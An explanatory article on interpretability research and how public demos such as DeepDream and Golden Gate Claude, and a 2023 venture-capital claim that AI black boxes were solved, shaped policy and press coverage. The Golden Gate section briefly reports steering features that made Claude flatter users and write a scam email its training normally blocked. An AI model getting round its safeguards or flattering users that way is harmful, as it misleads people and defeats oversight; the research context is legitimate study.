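# Public interpretability demonstrations and their effect on policy and public understanding

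## What interpretability research is and how it reaches the public

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of artificial intelligence models to explain why they behave as they do. They mainly study neural networks, the type of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. Researchers in the best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the steps of a network's computation. Most of their results reach only other specialists, but a few appear in forms meant for the public, such as interactive demos, illustrated articles and speeches.

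Such public demonstrations matter for policy because one common argument for regulating AI is that the systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but nobody understands why a system produces a given output. A demonstration that seems to explain this weakens the argument, or appears to, so it matters how much the researchers have actually found.

### Why nobody can read a model's reasons off its code

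When tax software rejects a return, a programmer can find the line of code that contains the rule. A neural network also runs on code, but that code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The network's behaviour comes from numbers called parameters, which no programmer picks. Developers start with arbitrary values, run examples through the network, measure how wrong the outputs are, adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes language models as "grown, not built", a popular version of the same point.

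Large language models are hard to interpret partly because they have billions of parameters or more, none of them labeled, but small networks can be hard to interpret too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break quantities into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

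### Activations, neurons and features

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, its activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations change with every input, so the word "bank" produces one list in a sentence about loans and another in a sentence about rivers. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers read:

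total after layer *n* = total after layer *n* − 1 + what layer *n* computes

This is convenient for researchers, since anything they add to the total at one layer passes on to the layers after it.

A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is one number in the list. Early researchers hoped to find neurons that each had a single, clear role. For example, a neuron might have a large activation at the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and push the model towards blue things when someone raises its activation. They found a few neurons with simple roles, such as tracking brackets or quotation marks, but many others were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

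The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Neuron 1 is then polysemantic, because it is active for both cats and chairs. Three neurons give only three pairs, which is no gain, but ten give 45 and a thousand give 499,500. Real networks use graded amounts rather than on-off pairs, and concepts that share neurons can interfere with one another. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every concept its own.

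If concepts are represented by combinations of neurons, it makes sense to look for those combinations. Researchers call such a combination a feature, meaning a pattern of activations that they associate with a concept, such as the cat pattern above. One common way to find many features at once is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Specialists disagree about what "feature" means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any set of directions in the space of activations, and leave what those directions mean to be tested. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a pattern that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. A newspaper reader who sees the phrase "the deception feature" cannot tell which meaning the researchers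 intended.

Probing is the simplest way to look for a concept. Suppose that texts about cats produce, on average, the activations [0.8, 0, 0.35] in a three-neuron network (the numbers are again from Astral Codex Ten). A basic probe multiplies a new text's activations by these, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A text that produces [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.665 and is probably about cats; one that produces [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08 and probably is not. A high score shows that information about cats is present, but not that the network uses it.

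To find out how a pattern of activations affects a model's output, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations while the model runs and then checking the output. For example, a researcher might delete the pattern for cats and see whether the model can still answer a question about kittens. Steering is an intervention that adds a feature or holds it at a set level to push the model's behaviour in one direction. If a researcher turns up the cat pattern, for instance, the model might bring cats into a recipe for soup.

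### Four grades of claim

Some of these methods support much stronger claims than others. Suppose a company's researchers study why its chatbot flatters people, and it has just warmly praised one user's bad poem.

| Grade | What the researchers have shown | The sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Located | A pattern of activations goes along with a concept | "A pattern in the model is active when it flatters people." |
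| Causal | Changing the pattern changes behaviour | "Turning the pattern up makes the model flatter people more." |
| Explanatory | The pattern accounts for a given behaviour | "The model praised the poem because of this pattern." |
| Complete | Researchers can account for the model as a whole | "Researchers now know why the model says what it says." |

A claim can move from the top of the table to the bottom without anyone lying. The researcher writes the table's first sentence in her notes and, after a steering experiment, the second in her paper. A colleague in communications wants a concrete example and chooses the poem. A headline writer has room for only nine words and leaves the poem out. From here on, overclaiming means stating or implying a higher grade than the evidence supports.

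Each step down the table needs evidence that the previous step did not supply. The located pattern might track politeness in general, or bad poems, and only an intervention can separate these. A successful intervention shows what happens when the model's activations are changed artificially, but leaves open what happened when the model praised the poem. It can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed activations along what looked like the right direction and got the expected behaviour, then got the same behaviour using a direction at right angles to it. The first result alone would have looked like proof that they had found the cause.

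To support the third sentence, the researchers would need to know whether the model would still have praised this poem without the pattern. Researchers attempt that kind of explanation with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others in producing one output. The fourth sentence covers all of the model's replies rather than one. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), and even then an explanation may identify one pathway and miss others that perform the same function.

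The word "understand" adds to the problem. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. The first half is close to the complete grade, but the second is far easier to satisfy. A team that steers a model successfully has accomplished a practical goal and could say in good faith that it understands the model to that extent, but few lay readers will realise that the claim is limited in this way.

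The nearest published parallel to the four grades is the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. Its rungs are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?), and evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Their worked example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers may say that refusal can be decoded there. If an intervention changes how often the model refuses, they may say that it does so under the conditions they tested, but they may not claim to have found "the" refusal mechanism or assume that the effect will hold against new tricks for getting round refusals. The first three grades roughly match the three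 rungs. The complete grade has no matching rung, because it is a claim about how much of the model the evidence covers.

Joshi and colleagues compared the strength of the wording with the strength of the method for 186 claims in 50 papers by specialists. Roughly half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, typically because of verbs such as "encodes" or a definite article, as in "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space is not the reason. These estimates are uncertain because language models did the labelling, and when one of them repeated the job under a fixed prompt, its rate fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the gap measures wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

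Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions on which its causal conclusions depend. However, they chose the ten by hand, and their follow-up with two human coders and thirty papers used only titles and abstracts, where such a section could hardly appear. Both studies provide only weak measurements, but they make it plausible that the slide can begin in the technical literature, before any journalist is involved.

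### The channels

A technical paper is the fullest account and the one outsiders are least likely to read. Company staff usually condense it into a post with pictures and a few chosen examples, which a busy reporter is likely to open first. A usable demo lets visitors produce the effect themselves. They typically see a causal result, a behaviour that changes when a setting changes, but they don't see how many other settings the researchers tried without success. Open tools such as Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features in a range of models, give visitors more power because they can choose their own examples and find the ones that don't fit.

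In a press interview or television segment, an editor decides which of the researcher's caveats to include. Testimony to a legislature is slower and goes on the record. Legislators can ask questions, though they may lack the background to ask difficult ones.

Second-hand explainers also reach many readers, and the same text can include both a simplified claim and its correction. An Astral Codex Ten guide to the field opens by defining mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind". A few paragraphs later, it reports that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A reader who stops after the first line comes away with something close to the claim that researchers can fully read an AI's mind.

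### History: demonstrations before 2023

Researchers had been looking inside neural networks since the 1980s, but the first demonstration to reach a mass audience was probably DeepDream, in 2015. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller, in *DeepDream*, an article drawn from his book *The Artist in the Machine*, dates its origin to early on 18 May. Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich whose official job was filtering spam and pornography from search results, wrote code that night to explore an image-recognition network layer by layer. He gave it a picture of a cat. The network had been trained on a collection of images that included 118 breeds of dog, and it produced a creature with two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches. He posted the images on an internal site, and colleagues in California shared them.

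*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the public account, followed on 18 June. It described holding the network's parameters fixed and adjusting an image until a chosen layer or output responded more strongly, the reverse of training, which keeps the images fixed and adjusts the parameters. The researchers could start from random noise and produce something like a banana. This did not work very well by itself, so they had to add a constraint that neighbouring pixels should resemble each other as they do in photographs. The pictures therefore partly reflect the engineers' choices as well as the network.

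The method did reveal a real fault. Images of "dumbbells" came out with a muscular arm attached, and the engineers suggested that "maybe" the network had never seen a dumbbell without one. They also admitted in their post that they understood "surprisingly little" of why some models work and others don't. Miller goes much further in his retelling, describing the images as the world seen through the machine's eyes and wondering whether Mordvintsev had found a way into its unconscious.

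Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream* on 1 July and invited people to post their own pictures under a hashtag. Web services and phone apps followed, and most users treated DeepDream as a picture filter. Google archived its *deepdream* repository in December 2023, closing it to further changes.

Later releases were meant for a narrower public. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) was an illustrated online article with grids of images that show how a network responds to each patch of a photograph. In April 2020, OpenAI released *Microscope*, a free website with pictures of every significant neuron in eight or nine image-recognition models. (The announcement gives both numbers; InfoQ (2020) reported eight, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine.) The site was meant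 to make claims about neurons easier to check. If a researcher claimed that one neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, others could follow links to all three neurons and check the claim in seconds rather than minutes.

DeepDream reached a much larger audience than Microscope but gave it far less to check. Neither announcement includes any measurement of what viewers came to believe.

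### How to tell whether a demonstration had an effect

If a company releases a demo in May and a legislature passes an AI bill in July, the timing suggests that the demo influenced the bill but proves almost nothing. The drafters may have finished in April, or an alarming new model may have prompted both the demo and the bill. Claiming that the demo changed the policy means claiming that the bill would have been different without it. This is a counterfactual claim, and timing is only evidence of association, the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation.

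Documents provide better evidence. If the bill, a committee report or an official strategy cites the research, somebody involved in the drafting knew of it. The citation may have been added after the decision was made, so it helps to check whether the wording changed between drafts and whether the passage citing the work has a practical effect, such as providing money or imposing a legal duty. An official's statement that a demonstration mattered to her is direct testimony about her motive, but officials like to appear well informed, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Her statement is stronger evidence if she made it at the time or if it was awkward for her to make.

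Researchers can measure a demonstration's effect on public beliefs by surveying people before and after it, but other news during that period could also change the answers. A better method is an experiment in which researchers show the demonstration to a randomly chosen group, show something else to a second group, and ask both the same questions. Asking people whether they feel they understand AI better measures their confidence, which a misleading demonstration could raise as easily as a good one. To find out whether people learned anything, researchers would have to ask which of the four grades the evidence supports.

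## The 2023 claim to governments that the black box problem was solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the British and American governments that AI models were no longer black boxes. The firm wrote that supporters of AI safety guidelines often point out that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements. This claim belongs to the complete grade, the category being one of four, and it covers AI models in general.

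### The letter, the evidence and the signatories

The sentence appeared in a letter to President Biden and in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote it in full in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They oppose the firm on regulation, so their commentary is not neutral.

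By 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed an executive order on AI, the letter was public. McNamara (2023), a supporter writing in *Open Source AI* the same day, described it as a warning about restrictions on open-source AI and complained that the order's definitions were too broad. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta; the economist Tyler Cowen; and John Carmack, a well-known programmer who hopes to build artificial general intelligence at his startup. An official with no background in machine learning could reasonably assume that a scientist of LeCun's standing had checked the technical claims. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to the US Senate at a bipartisan forum, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

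The date of the British submission is less certain. The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and Parliament set 5 September as the deadline for written evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares place the submission after the letter to Biden, which would make it about two months late. Its reference number, LLM0114 in a series that runs to at least LLM0120, also suggests it arrived late. The committee must have had it by 29 January 2024, when it ordered its report printed.

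### How the sentence served the case against regulation

*Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* argued that academics cannot afford the computing power to build large models, so they would struggle to take part in the field without open models, which anyone can download and run. It added that "overbearing regulations" could give China the lead in AI. It also warned against letting large companies form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted this last passage in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

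Opacity is an obvious objection to this argument. If nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does, nobody can rule out a hidden fault before the developer publishes the model, and publication is hard to reverse. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the same inquiry that people can get round any safeguards once a model is openly available, and that its capabilities then spread irreversibly. If the black box problem was solved, this objection lost much of its force. The firm that claimed this concluded that the advancements were "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models".

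That conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. Researchers who fully understood a model when it was released could not stop somebody else from retraining it afterward. The committee described how users of the online forum 4chan reportedly turned a leaked Meta model into hate speech chatbots within two weeks.

The firm also seems to have confused open models with open-source software. Anyone can read the rules in open-source software, but an open model is released as parameters, which are just as hard to interpret on a laptop as on a company's servers. Outside researchers need the parameters to study or change a model's activations, so open release lets more people do interpretability research, but it does not itself make the model interpretable.

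### The rebuttals and the admissions

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known" the statement was false. He added that it went beyond any reasonable misinterpretation. In 2024, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expressed the usual view among specialists when he said it was "quite accurate" that "we don't understand how neural networks work". If Anyone Builds It records similar admissions since then by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

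Two of the people behind the claim later admitted it was wrong. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the sentence making the claim "clearly incorrect", adding, "but I don't care much about that issue". Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. These admissions are better evidence against the claim than the rebuttals, since neither man had anything to gain by making them. Carmack's also shows that the signatures were a poor check on the science.

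Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked either government to correct the record. This can be partly checked for Britain, where the letters Parliament lists for the inquiry, the last from October 2024, include many from regulators and ministers but none from the firm.

A demonstration from late 2024, about a year after the letter, suggests how far the claim was from the truth. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had developed a way to label the activations of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, with short English descriptions of the text that made each one large. They asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activations at the word "bigger" had labels related to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the numbers are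 read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky started applauding, because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a mistake. It was a good causal result, but it concerned one error in one small model. He also notes that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to correct. He and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares put interpretability at less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

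### What the Lords committee concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not adopt the claim. In February 2024 it described large language models as "very complex and poorly understood", and gave their "black-box decision-making" as one reason it is hard to make them transparent and accountable. It explained the term much as interpretability researchers would, and noted that work to better understand the models' inner workings was under way. It expected some progress on interpretability within three years.

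Opacity also affected the committee's practical advice. The committee warned that if a model connected to the water, gas or electricity supply suddenly failed, engineers might find the fault extremely difficult to fix because the model was a black box. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, told the inquiry that the civil aviation industry designs its software so that people can find faults quickly. Engineers found the bug behind Britain's 2014 air traffic control failure within 45 minutes, for example. Nobody could yet analyse language models in this way, McDermid said. The committee decided that it was too early to consider using them in critical infrastructure or the legal system. It also listed interpretability among the problems to solve before a government-owned model could deliver substantial value.

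On these points it relied on other witnesses, citing the charity Sense about Science for its explanation of the black box, and Microsoft and Google among others for a list of models' current weaknesses, which included the difficulty of interpreting them. To help it spot a false technical claim, it had 41 expert witnesses, more than 900 pages of written evidence and a specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford.

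The committee was more receptive to the rest of the firm's submission. It cited the submission repeatedly, agreed that the danger of companies capturing their regulators was "real and growing", and wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It also thought concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. The firm cannot take much credit for these conclusions, because Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and the Open Markets Institute gave similar warnings about regulatory capture. The committee thought a complete ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, but it saw a "credible security risk" in their uncontrolled spread and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to review how far it was safe to publish some models' code, parameters and training data. The members would have had less reason to ask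 for this review if they had believed that recent advances guaranteed the integrity of open models.

The effect in Washington is less clear. The letter cannot have influenced the wording of the executive order, which Biden had already signed. Three months later, in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz was still calling parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The firm had evidently not got what it wanted by then. It is unknown whether the sentence changed the mind of any senator or White House official.

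### Did interpretability research prompt the claim?

The most obvious candidate for a "recent advancement" is *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper Anthropic published in October 2023, about a month before the letter. Anthropic's researchers trained a small text-predicting network with 512 neurons, then used sparse autoencoders to find roughly 2,000 to 100,000 features in it, depending on the experiment. The features were much easier for people to understand than the neurons. The main example in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an Astral Codex Ten post from the following month, is feature 2663, which was active when a text mentioned God. It made the network more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid" or "damn". It also made "-zilla" more likely, presumably because the network was too small to represent God and Godzilla separately.

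The researchers had some evidence that the features were more than an accident of one training run. When they trained two autoencoders separately on the same texts, features in the first typically had a close match in the second, with a median correlation of 0.72. But the number of features depended on the researchers' settings. An autoencoder with 512 features had a single feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, while one with 16,384 had separate features for "the" in machine learning, complex analysis and abstract algebra. It is not obvious which is the right list of the network's concepts.

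The paper was open about its main limit, which was size. Suppose that researchers want 100 times as many features as neurons in a layer of 10,000 neurons. This gives a million features. The autoencoder needs a parameter for each pairing of a neuron with a feature, and as many again to turn the features back into activations:

2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 20 billion parameters

That covers a single layer, and the researchers warned that training the autoencoder might cost more than training the original model. GPT-2, which was already obsolete, had 307,200 neurons, 600 times as many as the network they had studied. The researchers were still "quite hopeful", and wrote that much of the remaining work in mechanistic interpretability now depended on solving a difficult engineering problem. A venture capitalist might well take that as good news, because it suggests that more money could solve the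 problem.

The Astral Codex Ten post shows what a keen lay reader could take from the paper. It opens with the joke that nobody could look inside an AI "until now", and that Anthropic claims to have seen its soul. Later, it quotes the warning about size at length. It adds that even with a complete map of a model's features, researchers would still have to work out which combinations of them show, for example, whether the model judges people by racial stereotypes. Someone who read the whole post would not have thought the problem was solved.

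In a May 2024 critique of Anthropic's follow-up paper on a larger model, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that the company was overselling its interpretability work. One commenter thought part of the critique referred to Andreessen Horowitz's sentence and called that part unfair. He wrote that Anthropic's team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. As evidence, he quoted the team's leader, Chris Olah, who had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, "but the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Another commenter accused Andreessen Horowitz of lying to governments. Casper accepted that these points were basically fair. He still thought people should ask where officials and the public get the idea that the problem has been or will be solved, and he expected that statements such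 as "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to it.

Casper's example cannot have prompted the firm's sentence, because the statement he cited is about research from 2024 and the firm was already using the sentence in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* came out before the letter, but the only evidence of a connection is that the two appeared close together. If the firm met the September deadline for its British evidence, it had written the sentence before the paper appeared. At least one other project could have prompted the claim. In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, with results that the Astral Codex Ten post calls a mixture of the intriguing and "random gibberish". The firm may have had either project in mind, or neither. It had a strong motive to dismiss the black box problem whatever researchers wrote, and Carmack's admission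 suggests that not everyone involved was checking the science.

Casper's general worry is more plausible than this example of it. Olah's remark was supposed to show his caution, though a hurried reader could easily remember only that the scariest problem had gone away. Casper suggested that researchers might reasonably write defensively, to make their statements harder for interested parties to misuse. He acknowledged that this was annoying to ask and might not be worth the effort. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, writing defensively might mean mentioning that the network had 512 neurons in every sentence that calls its features interpretable. This would probably not have stopped Andreessen Horowitz, which could claim that a paper existed without quoting one. It would be more useful to a legislator's assistant who checks such a claim against the research but has time to read only the abstract.

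## Golden Gate Claude, May 2024

For about 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its chatbot, Claude, that brought nearly every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found a feature for the bridge inside the model and turned it up. The result was funny, but it also publicised *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which reported that sparse autoencoders worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic was then selling. The earlier paper *Towards Monosemanticity* had applied them to a network of 512 neurons, which left open whether they would work on a model that people used.

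### Finding the bridge

The researchers recorded activations from halfway through the model, in the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and the total contains fewer numbers than a layer of neurons, which made the work cheaper. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

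*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the list of activations at one token, *e*ᵢ is a list of weights for feature *i*, and *b*ᵢ is a single number that works as a threshold. The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, as a probe does. Any negative result becomes zero, so most features are off most of the time. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

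*x̂* = *a* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d*ᵢ is a feature's direction, meaning the pattern of activations it stands for, and *a* is a fixed list of numbers. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the weights, thresholds and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + *f*₃|*d*₃| + …)

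The left-hand term penalizes a bad copy, and the right-hand term penalizes using many features. The researchers set λ, which balances the two, to 5.

Suppose a tiny model has activations of only two numbers, and its autoencoder has a bridge feature with direction [0.6, 0.8] and a food feature with direction [1, 0]. At one token of a pretzel recipe, the activations are [2, 0.4]. The bridge feature has weights [0.6, 0.8] and a threshold of −2, so it scores 1.2 + 0.32 − 2 = −0.48, which becomes 0. The food feature has weights [1, 0] and a threshold of −0.2, so it scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. With *a* at zero, the decoder returns 1.8 × [1, 0] = [1.8, 0]. The autoencoder has correctly described the token as being about food, but its copy of the activations is off by [0.2, 0.4].

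Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with around 12 million working features.

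The researchers gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features were most active at the last word. The top feature seemed to be for the bridge itself. The features below it were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

To check the label, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand pieces of text on which the feature was active. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature was also active for photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, and for the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in other languages. This is good evidence at the located grade. They had more trouble measuring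 how reliably the feature is active when a text mentions the bridge, and left that for later work.

### Turning it up

To steer the model, the researchers split the activations into the autoencoder's copy and the error, changed the activity of one feature in the copy from *f*ᵢ to a chosen value *v*, and added the error back. The rest cancels out, leaving:

new *x* = *x* + (*v* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

In the pretzel example, suppose the bridge feature's highest activity on ordinary text is 3, and the researchers fix it at ten times that, or 30. The activations become [2, 0.4] + 30 × [0.6, 0.8] = [20, 24.4]. The recipe is still represented, but the bridge now accounts for most of both numbers. The later layers process this altered total, and the model produces its next token in the usual way. The researchers made the same change at every token in both the user's message and the reply.

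Templeton and colleagues report setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the maximum value seen on ordinary text. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked, but at this setting it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Values within the ordinary range were usually too weak to have an interesting effect, while values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model repeat one token forever. The researchers suspected that they needed such high values because they were raising only one feature, when related features are normally active together.

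The steered model was therefore in a state it would probably never reach by itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the feature does in normal use. But it is a stronger test of the label than it may appear, because the researchers chose the label from texts in which the feature was active, and steering then produced the effect the label predicted in conversations where the feature had been inactive.

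Other features gave similar results. Setting a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum made Claude flatter a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Turning up a feature for scam emails made Claude write one, which its training normally prevented. A feature for errors in code made Claude report a bug in correct code, and setting the same feature to a strongly negative value made Claude predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug.

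### The public release

The paper came out on Tuesday 21 May. Later that week Anthropic put the altered model on its website, behind a small bridge icon, so that people could "see the impact our interpretability work can have". The announcement did not give the strength of the setting. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

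In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer and blogger Willison called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested Golden Gate, for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels told him to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the bridge, which would remain open to pedestrians. These examples suggest that the demo was so effective because everyone could see that something had gone wrong with the model and what it was.

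Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It stressed that it had not retrained Claude or told it to play a part, either in the conversation or through hidden instructions. Visitors had to take this on trust, since hidden instructions to mention the bridge in every answer would probably have produced much the same conversation. The evidence for the causal claim was in the paper, and the public mostly saw an illustration of that claim.

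### What the press kept

Perrigo (2024) reported the research in TIME on the day the paper appeared, under the headline "No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That". The second sentence of the headline raises the complete grade only as a possibility. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic had announced a breakthrough towards solving the problem, and quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the beginnings of "an X-ray, or an MRI" for AI models. He also quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, as saying that really understanding these systems "would require a lot of progress".

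The *New York Times* was more restrained. The headline of Roose (2024), *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, matches what the paper supports almost exactly. The Deccan Herald's version for readers in India, *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, attributes the phrase "major breakthrough" to the researchers and reports Olah's caution that interpretability was still far from solved. It also reports his hope that even a small opening of the black box might help companies, regulators and the public "feel more confident that these systems can be controlled". That confidence is reasonable only if the systems are in fact easier to control, which the paper had not tested.

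Reporters could use Anthropic's own summary, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, as a convenient guide. The table shows which of the company's stated limits appear in the summary and the two articles.

| Limit | Anthropic's summary | Perrigo | Roose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers found only a small part of the model's features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the rest this way would cost too much | Yes | Yes | Yes |
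| A list of features does not explain how the model uses them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody has yet shown that the features improve safety | Yes | Yes | No |
| There is no agreed test of whether these are the right features | No | No | No |
| The researchers chose some of the main examples because they were clear | No | No | No |

The two journalists did fairly well. Each left out one limit from the summary, and neither mentioned the two found only in the paper. Both kept the limits that concern quantity, which are easy to explain and suggest that the method works but needs more computing power. The limits that concern validity are more awkward. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they could measure how well an autoencoder copies activations and how few features it uses, but that it was "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about".

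Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the paper reports that the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude has, and that finding them all would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude.

The summary's opening claim, that Anthropic had "identified how millions of concepts are represented", is a little strong. The autoencoders produced millions of features, but people had looked at very few of them. When the team compared features with neurons, it inspected a random 50 of each by hand and had Claude 3 Opus score 100 of each. The features were much easier to interpret, and many of the millions therefore probably correspond to something recognisable.

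Other outlets went further. In *World-first research dissects an AI's mind, and starts editing its thoughts*, New Atlas told readers that the "darkest ideas of humanity" were all in the model's concept maps. Templeton and colleagues had warned against reading much into this, because a model trained on text about lying will have a representation of lying whether or not it lies. The New Atlas writer, who described his own understanding as "bonehead-level", also wrote in a caption that a picture showed the effect of editing the model's "neural connection strengths". Those strengths are the model's parameters, which the researchers had not changed.

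The headline of AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024) was unhedged. Pastor and Alfaro's headline for *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* ended with "Until Now", although their opening paragraph said only that the situation "may soon change". VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* was much more cautious, crediting the team with making AI intelligible "to at least a very small degree", and Gizmodo noted that Anthropic might have business motives. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box*, written for people interested in politics, reported hope that companies would "soon have much more control over their creations". It attributed this to Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, but his statement to the *New York Times* did not include the word "soon".

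Overclaiming was therefore mostly limited to headlines and isolated sentences. A reader who finished the TIME or *New York Times* article would have known that the problem was unsolved, but might have thought that solving it only required more of the same work.

### Casper's critique

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next autoencoder paper, each with a probability. He was 99% confident that it would show people the texts that activate certain features and ask whether they looked coherent. Later items on his list were harder tasks, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods. When the paper came out, he judged that it had done the first three things on the list and none of the other seven.

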